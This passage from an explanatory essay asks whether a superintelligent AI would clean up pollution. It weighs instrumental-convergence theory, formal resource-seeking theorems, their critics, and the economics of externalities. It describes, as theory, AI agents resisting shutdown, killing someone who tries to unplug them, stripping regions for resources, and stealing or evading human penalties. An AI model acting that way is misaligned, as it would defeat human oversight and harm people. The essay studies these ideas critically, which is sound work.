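# Would a superintelligent AI clean up pollution?

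## What the question asks and who has answered it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. People who expect it to arrive often expect it to clean up the environment too. They usually argue first that a machine better than every human chemist and engineer could surely work out how to get plastic out of the sea or carbon dioxide out of the air. They then argue that it would do so, because it would share the planet with everyone else and a healthy planet would suit its own purposes. These two claims need separate evidence, because the first is about what such an AI could do and the second is about what it would have a reason to do.

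### The terms

Most writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter on AI ethics, quotes him as defining it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts wisdom and skill with people among those fields, as well as creativity in science. Newer definitions are looser. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Goldman (2026) describes superintelligence as the point at which AI systems can outperform the smartest humans. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for an AI that matches people at all tasks and "superintelligence" for one that goes far beyond them.

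Suppose a dry cleaner's shop has leaked solvent into a town's groundwater. The town needs a hydrologist to trace the leak, a chemist to choose a treatment, a lawyer, and someone to persuade the council to pay. A superintelligence would do each of those jobs better than the best human. But all of these definitions describe only ability, so an AI could meet any of them without caring whether the town's water is fit to drink.

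An agent's interests depend on its goals, which come in two kinds. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call final goals "terminal", give plastic as an example in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humanity makes plastic because it is useful, not because people love making it. The dry cleaner uses solvent for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares add that in a well-functioning mind an instrumental goal lasts only as long as it stays useful. The dry cleaner would stop using the solvent if something cheaper removed stains equally well.

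An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the actor. A dry cleaner who ruins a neighbour's well counts rent and solvent as costs, but not the damage to the well. A household that pays to clean a stream creates a benefit for everyone downstream, who pay nothing. In Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), Noah Gordon makes this point about removing carbon dioxide from the air. He writes that climate models rely on carbon removal growing a thousandfold within two or three decades, although nobody makes money by providing it.

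Cleaning up includes both abatement and remediation. Abatement means reducing new pollution at its source, as when the dry cleaner buys a sealed machine that recaptures the solvent. The machine doesn't remove solvent that has already reached the well. Remediation means removing pollution already in air, water or soil, or repairing the damage it did, as when a contractor pumps the old solvent out of the ground.

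### Three reasons to clean a river

Suppose an angler, a contractor and a brewer are cleaning up the same stretch of river. The angler loves the river, the council is paying the contractor, and the brewer needs the water for beer. Their work looks the same, but they will stop at different points. The angler will continue until the river is healthy again. The contractor will finish what the contract lists. The brewer will remove whatever spoils the beer, and will stop sooner if a new well turns out to be cheaper.

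A superintelligent AI might clean up pollution because it values a clean environment for its own sake (a final goal), because people tell it to and it obeys, or because a clean environment serves its other aims (an instrumental goal).

The popular assumption depends on the brewer's reason. For an AI to act like the angler, its makers would have to give it a love of nature, on purpose or by accident. For it to act like the contractor, people would have to order the cleanup and keep the AI obedient. Both are possible, and both depend on how the AI turns out. The claim that a superintelligence would clean up simply because it is clever requires a reason that would apply to an AI with almost any goals. Writers on AI use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. The central question here is whether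 clean air and clean rivers are among those shared goals.

People discussing this reason can easily confuse it with the other two. For example, someone might say that any intelligent being would see how foolish it is to wreck a planet. "Foolish" might mean that wrecking the planet is wrong, which would motivate an agent with the angler's values. It might mean that people would object, which matters to an agent that answers to people. Or it might mean that the AI would be worse off. Only the last is a claim about the AI's interests, and it needs its own support because it can be false even when the other two are true.

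### Two senses of "easy"

The word "easy" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean that a very capable agent has the knowledge, machines and energy to clean up with little effort, or that it is easy to get the agent to do it. The first does not guarantee the second. Litter may stay in a company car park for months even though an office worker could clear it in ten minutes.

In his essay, Suleyman is more confident about what AI could do than about whether people could control it. He predicts that AI will help deploy carbon removal at a meaningful scale. But he also asks how anyone would control a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers, or make it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer. He proposes building AI systems that stay within limits and serve particular human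 purposes, so the clean energy he forecasts would come from an AI that people still direct.

### The case that cleaning up is technically easy

A detailed argument that cleaning up pollution would be technically easy predates the current AI boom. *Unbounding the Future* (1991) by K. Eric Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, which the Foresight Institute hosts online, has a chapter on restoring the environment with molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology that would build products by controlling matter molecule by molecule. "Pollution is a sign of low technology," they write. They argue that nobody wants to make waste, which is a by-product of industry's poor control of matter, and that people would stop dumping it if they had a cleaner way to get what they want.

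The chapter then turns from abatement to remediation, because the residues of twentieth-century industry would remain in the ground and the air after the industry itself had gone. It proposes machines that would break down toxic compounds where they lie, and says such methods should also work on the excess carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Its claims about living things are more cautious, because restoring an ecological balance after people have brought rabbits to Australia is harder than removing a chemical. So an agent with complete command of chemistry might still find part of the repair difficult.

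The same authors distinguish what is possible from what is likely. They warn that their green vision will not come about automatically and that a powerful technology can be used for good or ill. They do expect the politics to get easier, because resistance to environmental protection has economic roots and would collapse once clean production was also the cheap way to get rich. But throughout their argument, the motive comes from human wishes. The chapter begins with the 1970s, when people in the West started to count clean water, owls and wolves as part of their wealth. If a superintelligence replaced the human engineers, the technical argument may well survive, perhaps in a stronger form, but the AI may or may not count these things as wealth.

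### What company leaders have promised

The heads of AI companies have made the best-known promises, mostly about the climate. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay that listed "fixing the climate" among future triumphs, along with founding a space colony and discovering all of physics (Fortune, 2024). In remarks published by MIT Sloan, Altman said that if training powerful AI took even 1% of the world's electricity and the AI then helped to find carbon-free energy or better carbon capture, that would be "a massive win".

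Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Time's Billy Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that the only way he sees of solving climate change is more technology, some of it AI-assisted, because people will not organise collective action quickly enough. He compared AI to the cavalry. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published on 18 June, he said he was sure AI would help with climate, energy and disease, and that he would worry about them much more if nothing like AI were on the way. Few of these statements mention pollution by name, but Hassabis told the broadcaster Hannah Fry that a breakthrough in clean, cheap energy "helps directly with energy and pollution", according to a transcript, Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*.

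In November 2025, Suleyman predicted cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040, with AI playing a big part. The most recent of these promises came on 23 September 2026, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, spoke to Ezra Klein of The New York Times. Huang said the world would certainly burn much more fossil fuel within four or five years, but that anyone who wanted to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI". He left the technology open, and Jacobin quotes him as saying it could be solar, nuclear fission, fusion or hydropower. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports his view that AI would help by speeding up investment in sustainable energy over the longer run.

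Gordon collects other hopes from the industry, and they differ in kind. The investor Reid Hoffman thinks AI could help people build fusion power, which would be abatement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for clean energy and lab-grown meat, which are also abatement, and for the removal of carbon from the atmosphere, which is remediation. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, has suggested that AI could improve the science of cooling the Earth with particles in the stratosphere. That would be neither abatement nor remediation, since the particles would reflect sunlight without removing carbon dioxide. Most of these hopes amount to cleaner energy. Cheap fusion would prevent a lot of new smoke and soot, but it would not remove the mercury that coal plants have already left in lake beds.

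These forecasts also come from people with a stake in the product, and they include little detail about method. James Temple (2024) responded to Altman within days in MIT Technology Review. He argued that nobody is in a position to promise a fixed climate, and that anyone who does so misunderstands the problem, because technical breakthroughs alone cannot solve global warming. He also objected to the suggestion that AI's current electricity use hardly matters because abundant clean power will follow.

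Gordon is milder about the boosters' motives. He allows that they need not be dishonest, and that it would be unreasonable to demand a full account of a technology nobody has invented yet. But he objects that technology may not change political relations fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. He and Hassabis start from much the same observation, that people are slow to act together. Hassabis concludes that technology will have to do the job instead. Gordon replies that someone still has to deploy the technology, under the same competitive pressures that stop even well-meaning AI firms from slowing down. Hassabis agrees about the firms. In the Stanford conversation he described the AI laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by not cooperating although all would do better if they cooperated.

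*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* questions AI's ability instead, and rejects the idea of worsening climate change now in the hope that a superintelligence will repair it later. It argues that nobody knows how to build such a system and that its answers might come too late to help. Its evidence for the weakness of AI is mostly from 2023 or before and is now dated. By October 2026, Gordon could point to systems that outperform people on some of the hardest tests ever devised. The chapter also complains that enthusiasts offer very little explanation of *how* superhuman abilities would solve problems like global warming, and that complaint has held up better.

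Altman, Hassabis, Suleyman and Huang all describe AI as something people will use on a problem people have chosen. An AI used this way would clean up pollution because people asked it to, and none of the four gives a reason it would want a clean planet itself. Their promises therefore don't settle the central question, even if they all come true.

### Whether an AI would want a clean planet

In *Could AI Become Angry at Humans for Causing Environmental Destruction?*, published in Merion West by early 2025, the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan predicts that a human-level AI will judge people to be poor stewards of the Earth. He writes that, like "any intelligent person", it would prefer a stable, biodiverse planet full of renewable resources it could use to an ecological wasteland. Istvan is writing about AGI, not superintelligence, but his reasoning isn't specific to human-level AI.

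Istvan mixes two motives, self-interest and concern for other species. The resources "available to it" are a self-interested reason, like the brewer's, and so is his closing picture of the AI as a new apex predator protecting its self-interest on a compromised planet. The anger in the title fits the angler's motive, because an AI would resent what humans have done to other species only if it already cared about them. Before reaching his conclusion, Istvan discusses the ethics of predation, including the philosopher Jeff McMahan's suggestion that people might reduce the suffering of prey by changing or eliminating predators. That discussion is about what an agent ought to value and has little bearing on what would be useful to a machine.

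He suggests that the AI might then give people technological fixes, subdue their drive for more and more, or go on strike. It might even come to agree with the activist Les Knight, who wants humanity to die out by no longer having children so that ecosystems can recover. An AI that wanted a clean planet badly enough would therefore not necessarily be good for the people living on it.

In Merion West, Istvan also reports the opposing view, that an AI will not care about the environment because it is a machine and has little need of nature. He names no one who holds this view. Among named writers, Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to it, although their page on goals does not discuss nature. They consider three deliberately silly final goals: calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond, and keeping a reward button pressed. They argue that factories would help with all three,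 by building computers to calculate pi, synthesising the diamond, or producing walls and weapons to guard the button. A realistic AI would have stranger and more numerous goals, and at least one would probably call for large-scale infrastructure.

This goes further than the sceptics in Istvan's article, who expect an indifferent AI that would leave the rivers roughly as it found them. An AI that covers the land with factories might leave them much worse. Both replies are objections to Istvan's comparison of the AI with an intelligent person. People prefer a living planet to a wasteland partly because they eat, drink and breathe, whereas an AI runs on electricity and hardware. Istvan would have to show that the hardware, or something else the AI wants, depends on the state of the air, water and soil.

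## What theories of instrumental goals say about the environment

If a clean environment helped with almost every final goal, Istvan would not need to assume anything about an AI's character. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each listed things that they argue do help this widely. Neither list includes clean air, clean water or healthy soil.

### Why a chess robot would want more than chess

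The argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in print in February 2008. Omohundro wanted to show that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. In a talk about the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

Omohundro assumes an agent that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, whatever kind of software it runs on. A game-playing robot that makes its algorithms more efficient will play better in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. Some improvements remove inconsistent preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever and end up no better off by its own standards. He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent without such weaknesses behaves as if it maximised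 expected utility, the average desirability of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The robot would also protect its goal, because a robot that came to want something else would play less chess. It would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it couldn't play chess while switched off. And it would want more space, time, free energy and matter, since an agent can do almost anything better with more of them.

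Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes these drives as tendencies an agent will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. He points out that nothing in the robot's utility function penalizes murder, so it might kill a person who kept trying to unplug it. The function doesn't penalize poisoning a river either, so if the robot compares two plans for getting more computing power and one of them poisons a river, that won't affect how it ranks them.

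The drive toward efficiency could reduce some pollution. Omohundro expects an AI to make every joule and every atom serve its goal, and he mentions solar and fusion energy as a possible benefit of the drive to acquire resources. A factory run this way might well emit less, much as Drexler and his co-authors hoped molecular manufacturing would. But an efficient agent saves an atom because it has a use for it. Burnt fuel has already given up its energy, so capturing the carbon dioxide would use power that a chess-playing robot could put toward chess.

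Omohundro adds that a rational system divides its resources so that one more unit would help its goal equally wherever it was used. The robot would therefore put resources into a cleanup only if this won it as many games as putting them into faster processors.

### Intelligence without a love of rivers

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a very intelligent mind would not necessarily value the right things. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can apply that skill to any end, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

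Istvan can't infer from an AI's intelligence that it would prefer a biodiverse planet, even if a superintelligence could discover that wrecking a living planet is wrong. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational agent. But an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them, or it could grasp them and have a stronger competing desire. The thesis covers only which goals are possible, and these include valuing rivers as well as counting sand. It leaves open which goals engineers will produce.

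Bostrom thinks people can predict some of the means an agent will choose even without knowing its final goals. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five such goals. Self-preservation helps because an agent that still exists can keep working on its final goal. Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged, helps because a later self with other goals would work on something else. Cognitive enhancement improves the agent's decisions. Better technology lets it get more of what it wants from the same inputs. More resources let it build and compute more, keep backups and set up defences.

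Bostrom thinks an agent's demand for resources could be unlimited. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking the count. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to harvest distant matter, to defend the planet and compute better plans for it. In that case, acquiring resources would serve the Earth. But Bostrom has to assume that the agent cares about the planet as a final goal, because that care doesn't follow from the five instrumental goals.

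### Two routes to a clean river

In particular circumstances, one of the five instrumental goals might still lead an AI to clean up the environment. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if an agent wants to play good chess, and can't play while it is off, it should try to stay on. The equivalent argument for pollution is that if an agent wants to play good chess, and will play worse while the river is dirty, it should clean the river. The logic is just as good, but the premise that a dirty river makes the agent play worse may well be false.

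Self-preservation could give a superintelligent AI a reason to clean up pollution if the pollution wore out its machines. Even then, cleaning it up would have to take fewer resources than any other way of keeping the machines running. Omohundro says a self-protective system would harden its hardware, store its data redundantly and spread copies of itself over many places. These measures all work in a polluted environment, as does local protection such as a filter on an air intake. Bostrom notes that software can move to a new body or duplicate itself, so a particular machine may not matter much to it.

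An agent could also clean up pollution to acquire resources. The waste might contain something the agent could use, such as copper in old mine tailings, or the agent might need clean water, perhaps to cool its computers. But it would compare the cleanup with using another river or treating only the water that enters its pipes. In that comparison, it would count only the benefits to its own projects, not the gains to everyone downstream, which would be an externality.

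An agent with nearly any final goal might clean up pollution if that helped it achieve the goal, but it would stop once cleaning up no longer helped. Bostrom similarly warns that even if people arranged things so that an AI with an arbitrary goal did best by promoting human welfare, the AI would change its conduct as soon as it expected to do better some other way.

### A universe divided into regions

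Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into mathematics. (Nate Soares is the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.) They wanted to know what an agent would do to a part of the world it doesn't care about, because some critics had suggested that a powerful AI would simply leave humanity alone. Their model rests on these assumptions:

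- The universe has a finite number of regions, and each region is always in one of a finite number of states.
- A region's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there. Regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources.
- At each step the agent shares out its resources among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. An action may use resources up, return them or yield new ones, and each region always offers at least one action that needs none.
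- The agent assigns a value to each possible state of each region. Its total utility is the sum of those values when the story ends: U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ.
- Out of all the plans its resources allow, the agent picks one with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to every state the region could be in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action "null" if it yields no new resources. In their model, a null action never has instrumental value, though an agent that cares about the region itself may still find it worthwhile. A cleanup that uses energy and produces nothing the agent can reuse is a null action, so in this model an indifferent agent has no positive reason to do it.

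*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* calls a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns the resources the agent puts in, plus some extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Theorem 1 says that if a region offers a cheap lunch compatible with one of the agent's best overall plans, and the agent is indifferent to the region, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from there. Theorem 2 adds the condition that the extra resources let the agent do better elsewhere, and concludes that every one of its best plans then takes resources from the region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. It will still take the resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's state could make to its utility.

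"Taking resources" can be fairly harmless in these theorems, because a few solar panels on bare rock would satisfy them. The outcome is harsher in a toy example called the Bit Universe, where every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions given more weight than others. If a region has no weight, the agent burns all its bits, or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. If the region has some weight, the agent still leaves at most one 0 there and burns the other 0s or turns them into 1s.

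The Bit Universe doesn't include cleanup, since nothing in it can restore an X. In its second case, an agent that cares about a region remakes it to suit its own preferences, so an AI that cares about nature might not preserve it. For example, an AI that valued clear water above everything else might remove the algae and fish from a lake along with the solvent.

### A lake worth five units

To illustrate the theorems, suppose an AI wants only to calculate digits of pi in a data centre away from a polluted lake, and each unit of resources it uses there adds one point of utility. Leaving the lake alone changes its utility by 0. Cleaning the lake uses up two units of resources, a change of −2. Draining the water and mining the bed brings in five units, a change of +5.

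An AI that is indifferent to the lake strips it. If stripping is impossible, the AI leaves the lake polluted, because doing so has a value of 0 and cleaning has a value of minus 2. It would be willing to clean the lake only if spare resources were worthless to it. All three options would then tie, and the model could not be used to predict which one the AI would take. Bostrom's example of the AI with the 32 paperclips suggests that this situation might be rare.

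In the next case, the AI puts some value on the lake for its own sake. The first column of the table shows that value for a stripped, a polluted and a clean lake, and the next three columns show the total for each choice.

| Value of the lake: stripped / polluted / clean | Strip | Leave | Clean | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 | 0 | −2 | strips it |
| 0 / 3 / 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | strips it |
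| 0 / 6 / 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | leaves it |
| 0 / 6 / 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | cleans it |

The AI in the second row cares about the lake but strips it anyway. This follows from Theorem 3, since the lake can make a difference of at most 4 and stripping brings in 5. The polluted lake is safe from stripping only if it is worth more than 5 to the AI. An AI could easily value the lake enough to spare it but not enough to clean it, as in the third row. It will clean the lake only if the clean lake is worth more than 7 to it, and at least 2 more than the polluted one. If the difference is exactly 2, the AI could either clean the lake or leave it polluted.

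An AI can also clean up for instrumental reasons. Suppose the AI is again indifferent to the lake, but cool, clean water for its data centre would be worth 8 points. Cleaning now scores 6, which beats stripping at 5. But if a filter on the intake pipe supplies the same water for one unit, the filter scores 7, and the AI leaves the lake dirty. The AI in the last row of the table would gain nothing from the filter, because it values the lake itself.

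Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the real Earth would be worth stripping for resources to an AI. Each square metre of land receives something like ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants on an average square metre hold roughly ten times that much energy. They argue that greater resources in space wouldn't protect the Earth, since an AI could take both, although that depends on how many resources it would use up in stripping the Earth. The AI researcher Mark Waser had argued that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree, for as long as trading brings in more than taking. Townspeople could get the AI to clean their lake by offering it something it valued at more than seven units, if it couldn't simply seize what they offered. The AI would use two units on the cleaning and forgo five by not stripping.

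### Wanting a resource and going after it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that resource-seeking is as widespread as Bostrom suggests. He argues that Bostrom conflates the claim that more resources would help an agent with the claim that trying to get them would be rational. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at that goal if it stopped to stockpile resources.

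Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires. He proves that in any single decision, Sia is just as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. When she has three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each. If cleaning the lake is one of the three, that sounds far better than anything in Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

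Benson-Tilsen and Soares model what happens to a region when the agent is indifferent to it. In Gallow's model, Sia can have desires about everything, including lakes, and when her desires are random she is almost never exactly indifferent. If she cleans the lake, it may be because she happens to like clean lakes, as the angler does, and she was equally likely to prefer dirty ones. The result therefore gives no reason to clean that intelligent agents in general would share. The guaranteed minimum also falls as the number of options grows, and is 12.5% with four.

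Gallow does find three biases that hold even for random desires. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. None of the three biases clearly favours cleaning up pollution. Repairing an ecosystem can leave a lot to chance. The bias towards later choices may count against draining a lake permanently, but a polluted lake can often be cleaned later, so leaving it alone keeps that choice open. The bias towards keeping her desires would protect indifference to lakes as much as love of them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an AI that began by loving lakes might not go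 on doing so.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Gallow rejects. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He proves that if one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. He thinks money, energy and computing power roughly fit this second case, with some idealisation.

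But Tarsney also admits that one real option rarely gives an agent clearly more power than another, because most choices rule out some futures. Stripping the lake brings in five units but rules out every future that still has the lake in it, so by this measure neither stripping it nor leaving it gives more power. He expects the argument to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. His result slightly supports the case that an AI would seek resources, but it doesn't support the case that it would clean up pollution, because cleaning uses up resources.

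### Who decides what the lake is worth

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, accepts much of the mathematics. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he makes the same distinction as Gallow and also asks how badly an AI would want resources. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that an AI would disempower humanity for resources, someone has to show that it would want them badly enough to do so. Thorstad notes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning, and he finds the results about indifferent agents plausible but hardly new.

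Thorstad's objection to the Bit Universe bears on pollution. The weight the agent gives each region is part of the set-up, and in a real system the designers would presumably choose it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer no reason to expect a low weight for the region where people live. If the designers made it large, the same mathematics would imply that the agent moves resources *into* that region. In the lake example, this choice corresponds to the last row of the table. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that human preferences are too complicated for an AI to satisfy by accident, but Thorstad replies that their theorems don't establish this.

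Thorstad shows how an AI might come to clean up, but the reason would come from its makers, who would have to want the lake clean and not just undrained. He also suggests ways to stop an AI from making terrible trades. Designers could cap its utility function, make it risk-averse, or forbid certain acts whatever the benefit. A rule against draining lakes would remove the option worth five units, and the AI would then leave the lake polluted, for 0, rather than clean it, for minus 2.

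Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about how far an AI would go. They write that a country seeking power need not obliterate its rivals, since it may give at least modest weight to their people's welfare. That might be enough to save those people, depending on how much the country would gain by destroying them. But modest weight wasn't enough to save the lake in the second row, and this kind of restraint doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to repair anything.

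This dispute is about how dangerous an AI would be. If the critics are right, an AI may have little interest in stripping the planet of its resources, but that doesn't explain why it would clean up pollution.

### From idealised agents to real systems

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals," by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, acknowledges that its model keeps the agent separate from its environment. No region contains the agent's hardware and nothing in the air or water can damage it, so the agent has no reason to clean up pollution to protect itself. The paper mentions a crude repair, which is to add regions whose bad states leave the agent unable to act. In that version, a cleanup could be worth the resources it used if the agent had no way to protect itself with fewer.

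They also concede that independent regions are unrealistic. In the model, an agent can burn everything in one region without dirtying the air in the next, but real smoke drifts, and that is the main reason pollution is a problem. An AI that cared about a forest would have to consider the power station upwind, even if it was indifferent to the land under the station. Allowing for drift would give some agents a reason, missing from the theorems, to reduce pollution.

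The agent in the model also never misses a good plan. Real systems rely on approximations, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that a powerful system resembling their agent would probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. They leave open whether real AI resembles their agent. A commenter on *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that nobody worries about rocks grabbing power because rocks have no purposes that power would serve. The essay's author agrees that what goes on inside a system affects whether it would converge on such goals at all.

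Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses an experiment in which an agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful kept chopping as fast as it could in new environments, and deforested them. He responds that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that a language model understands far more about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

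That is decent evidence that such a model can tell what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it controlled factories and had something to gain, since a model gives up nothing by answering a hypothetical question. An AI could also understand that people want a clean lake without valuing one itself.

Gallow ends by asking for more empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Predicting whether an AI would clean up pollution requires the same work and some engineering, because the theorems take both the AI's desires and the effects of pollution on it as assumptions. Whether a dirty lake would hinder an AI depends on corrosion, cooling and the price of filters, and whether the AI would care about the lake anyway depends on how people build and train it.

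## When an actor gains by cleaning up

In the lake example, an AI that could buy a cheap filter left the water dirty. Economists have studied this kind of choice for a century, usually by looking at factories. Most of their reasoning applies to any actor that pursues its own goals efficiently.

### Why factories make too much smoke

The standard account comes from *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), by the English economist Arthur Pigou. He separates an activity's private net product, which goes to the person paying for it, from its social net product, which counts the effects on everyone. Industrialists generally care only about the private product. They move money until it earns the same private return everywhere, which serves society only where the two products are equal. One of Pigou's examples is factory smoke. *Anatomy of Market Failure I*, an essay on the history of the idea, quotes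 him as calling it a "heavy uncharged loss on the community".

Suppose a factory can run up to five shifts a day. The first earns 50, the second 40, then 30, 20 and 10, and the smoke from each shift does 25 of damage to the neighbours. The owner runs all five. But the last two shifts together earn 30 and do 50 of damage, so the owner and neighbours together would do best with three. A tax of 25 a shift, equal to the damage, would make the owner stop at three. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. It requires an authority that can estimate the damage and make the polluter pay.

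In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase objected that stopping the smoke also harms the factory. He argued that if the law clearly assigned rights, and bargaining cost nothing, the two sides could reach the best result without a tax. If the factory has a right to make smoke, the neighbours can pay it between 30 and 50 to drop the last two shifts. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory can pay them between 75 and 120 for permission to run the first three. Three shifts run in both cases, although different people end up richer. Coase knew that real bargaining is costly. Thousands of households would have to find one another, agree on who pays what, and check that the factory kept its word.

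Both remedies also need a polluter who can't ignore the other side. The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and people can punish a theft or let it go. The threat of punishment works only if punishment would leave the AI worse off than buying. People must also lose less by punishing the theft than they lose from the theft itself, since otherwise the AI can predict that they will let it go.

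Thompson applies the same reasoning to an AI that pollutes while making paperclips, because pollution takes value from people without paying them. A pollution tax could therefore work on a superintelligence that governments could still fine or disconnect. It would not deter one that could evade any penalty, as Thompson assumes the AI can in his later scenarios.

### A rule for a self-interested actor

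Suppose nobody taxes or pays the AI, and it has to decide what to do about existing pollution. It can accept the damage to the things it values, a loss of *d*; clean up, at a cost of *C*; or buy local protection, such as filters, at a cost of *F*. If the protection works perfectly, the AI picks the option with the smallest loss, so it cleans up only if *C* < *d* and *C* < *F*.

The rule doesn't include the total damage, which counts the harm to everyone else. Suppose the pollution does 100 units of damage, 10 of them to the AI's own assets. Cleaning up costs 20 units, and filters cost 1.

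| Choice | Cost to the AI | Cost to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put up with it | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Buy filters | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| Clean up | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The AI buys filters. Cleaning up would have been by far the best choice for the world, and the AI may know this. Being smarter wouldn't change its decision unless it found a way to clean up for less than the price of the filters.

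Raising the damage to the AI's assets from 10 to 50 doesn't change the decision either. Cleaning up would now be better than doing nothing, but the filters still cost only 1. If the filters stop only 60% of the damage, however, the AI's total loss is 21, including the cost of the filters, and cleaning up is the better choice at 20. So a self-interested AI would be most likely to remove pollution that harms machines and that inexpensive protection can't keep out. How much pollution fits this description and how much a cleanup would really cost both have to be measured.

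An actor may also gain by cleaning up only part of the pollution. Suppose the AI from the earlier example, which suffers 10 units of damage, can't buy filters, and that removing the first half of the pollution costs 4 units and the second half 16. Removing each half would spare the AI 5 units of damage, so it removes the first and leaves the second. Everyone else gains 45 units and would have gained another 45 if the AI had continued. An AI with selfish reasons could therefore do people a lot of good by accident and still leave half the pollution.

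Both of the economists' remedies would work in the table's example. If a government charged the AI more than 19 units for leaving the pollution in place, cleaning up would be cheaper than buying filters and paying the charge. People could instead pay the AI to clean up. It would need at least 19 units, because cleaning up costs that much more than buying filters, and people would gain from any payment below 90. The charge would have to apply to existing pollution, because an ordinary tax on new emissions does nothing about solvent that leaked thirty years ago.

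Thompson suggests such a payment for a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in human property but does harm as a side effect. He argues that the larger the harm, the more reason people would have to find a way to pay. But people who were willing to pay might still be unable to. Those whose crops had failed would have less to offer, and a self-sufficient AI might want nothing they had. Each household would also prefer that the others paid.

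### One AI that owns everything

If a single AI ran the whole economy and owned every factory, farm and river, it would seem to bear all the losses from its own pollution. Coase discusses the same idea on a smaller scale, using a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. The two can bargain, but one firm could also own both the herd and the field, and it would then count the trampled crops among its own losses.

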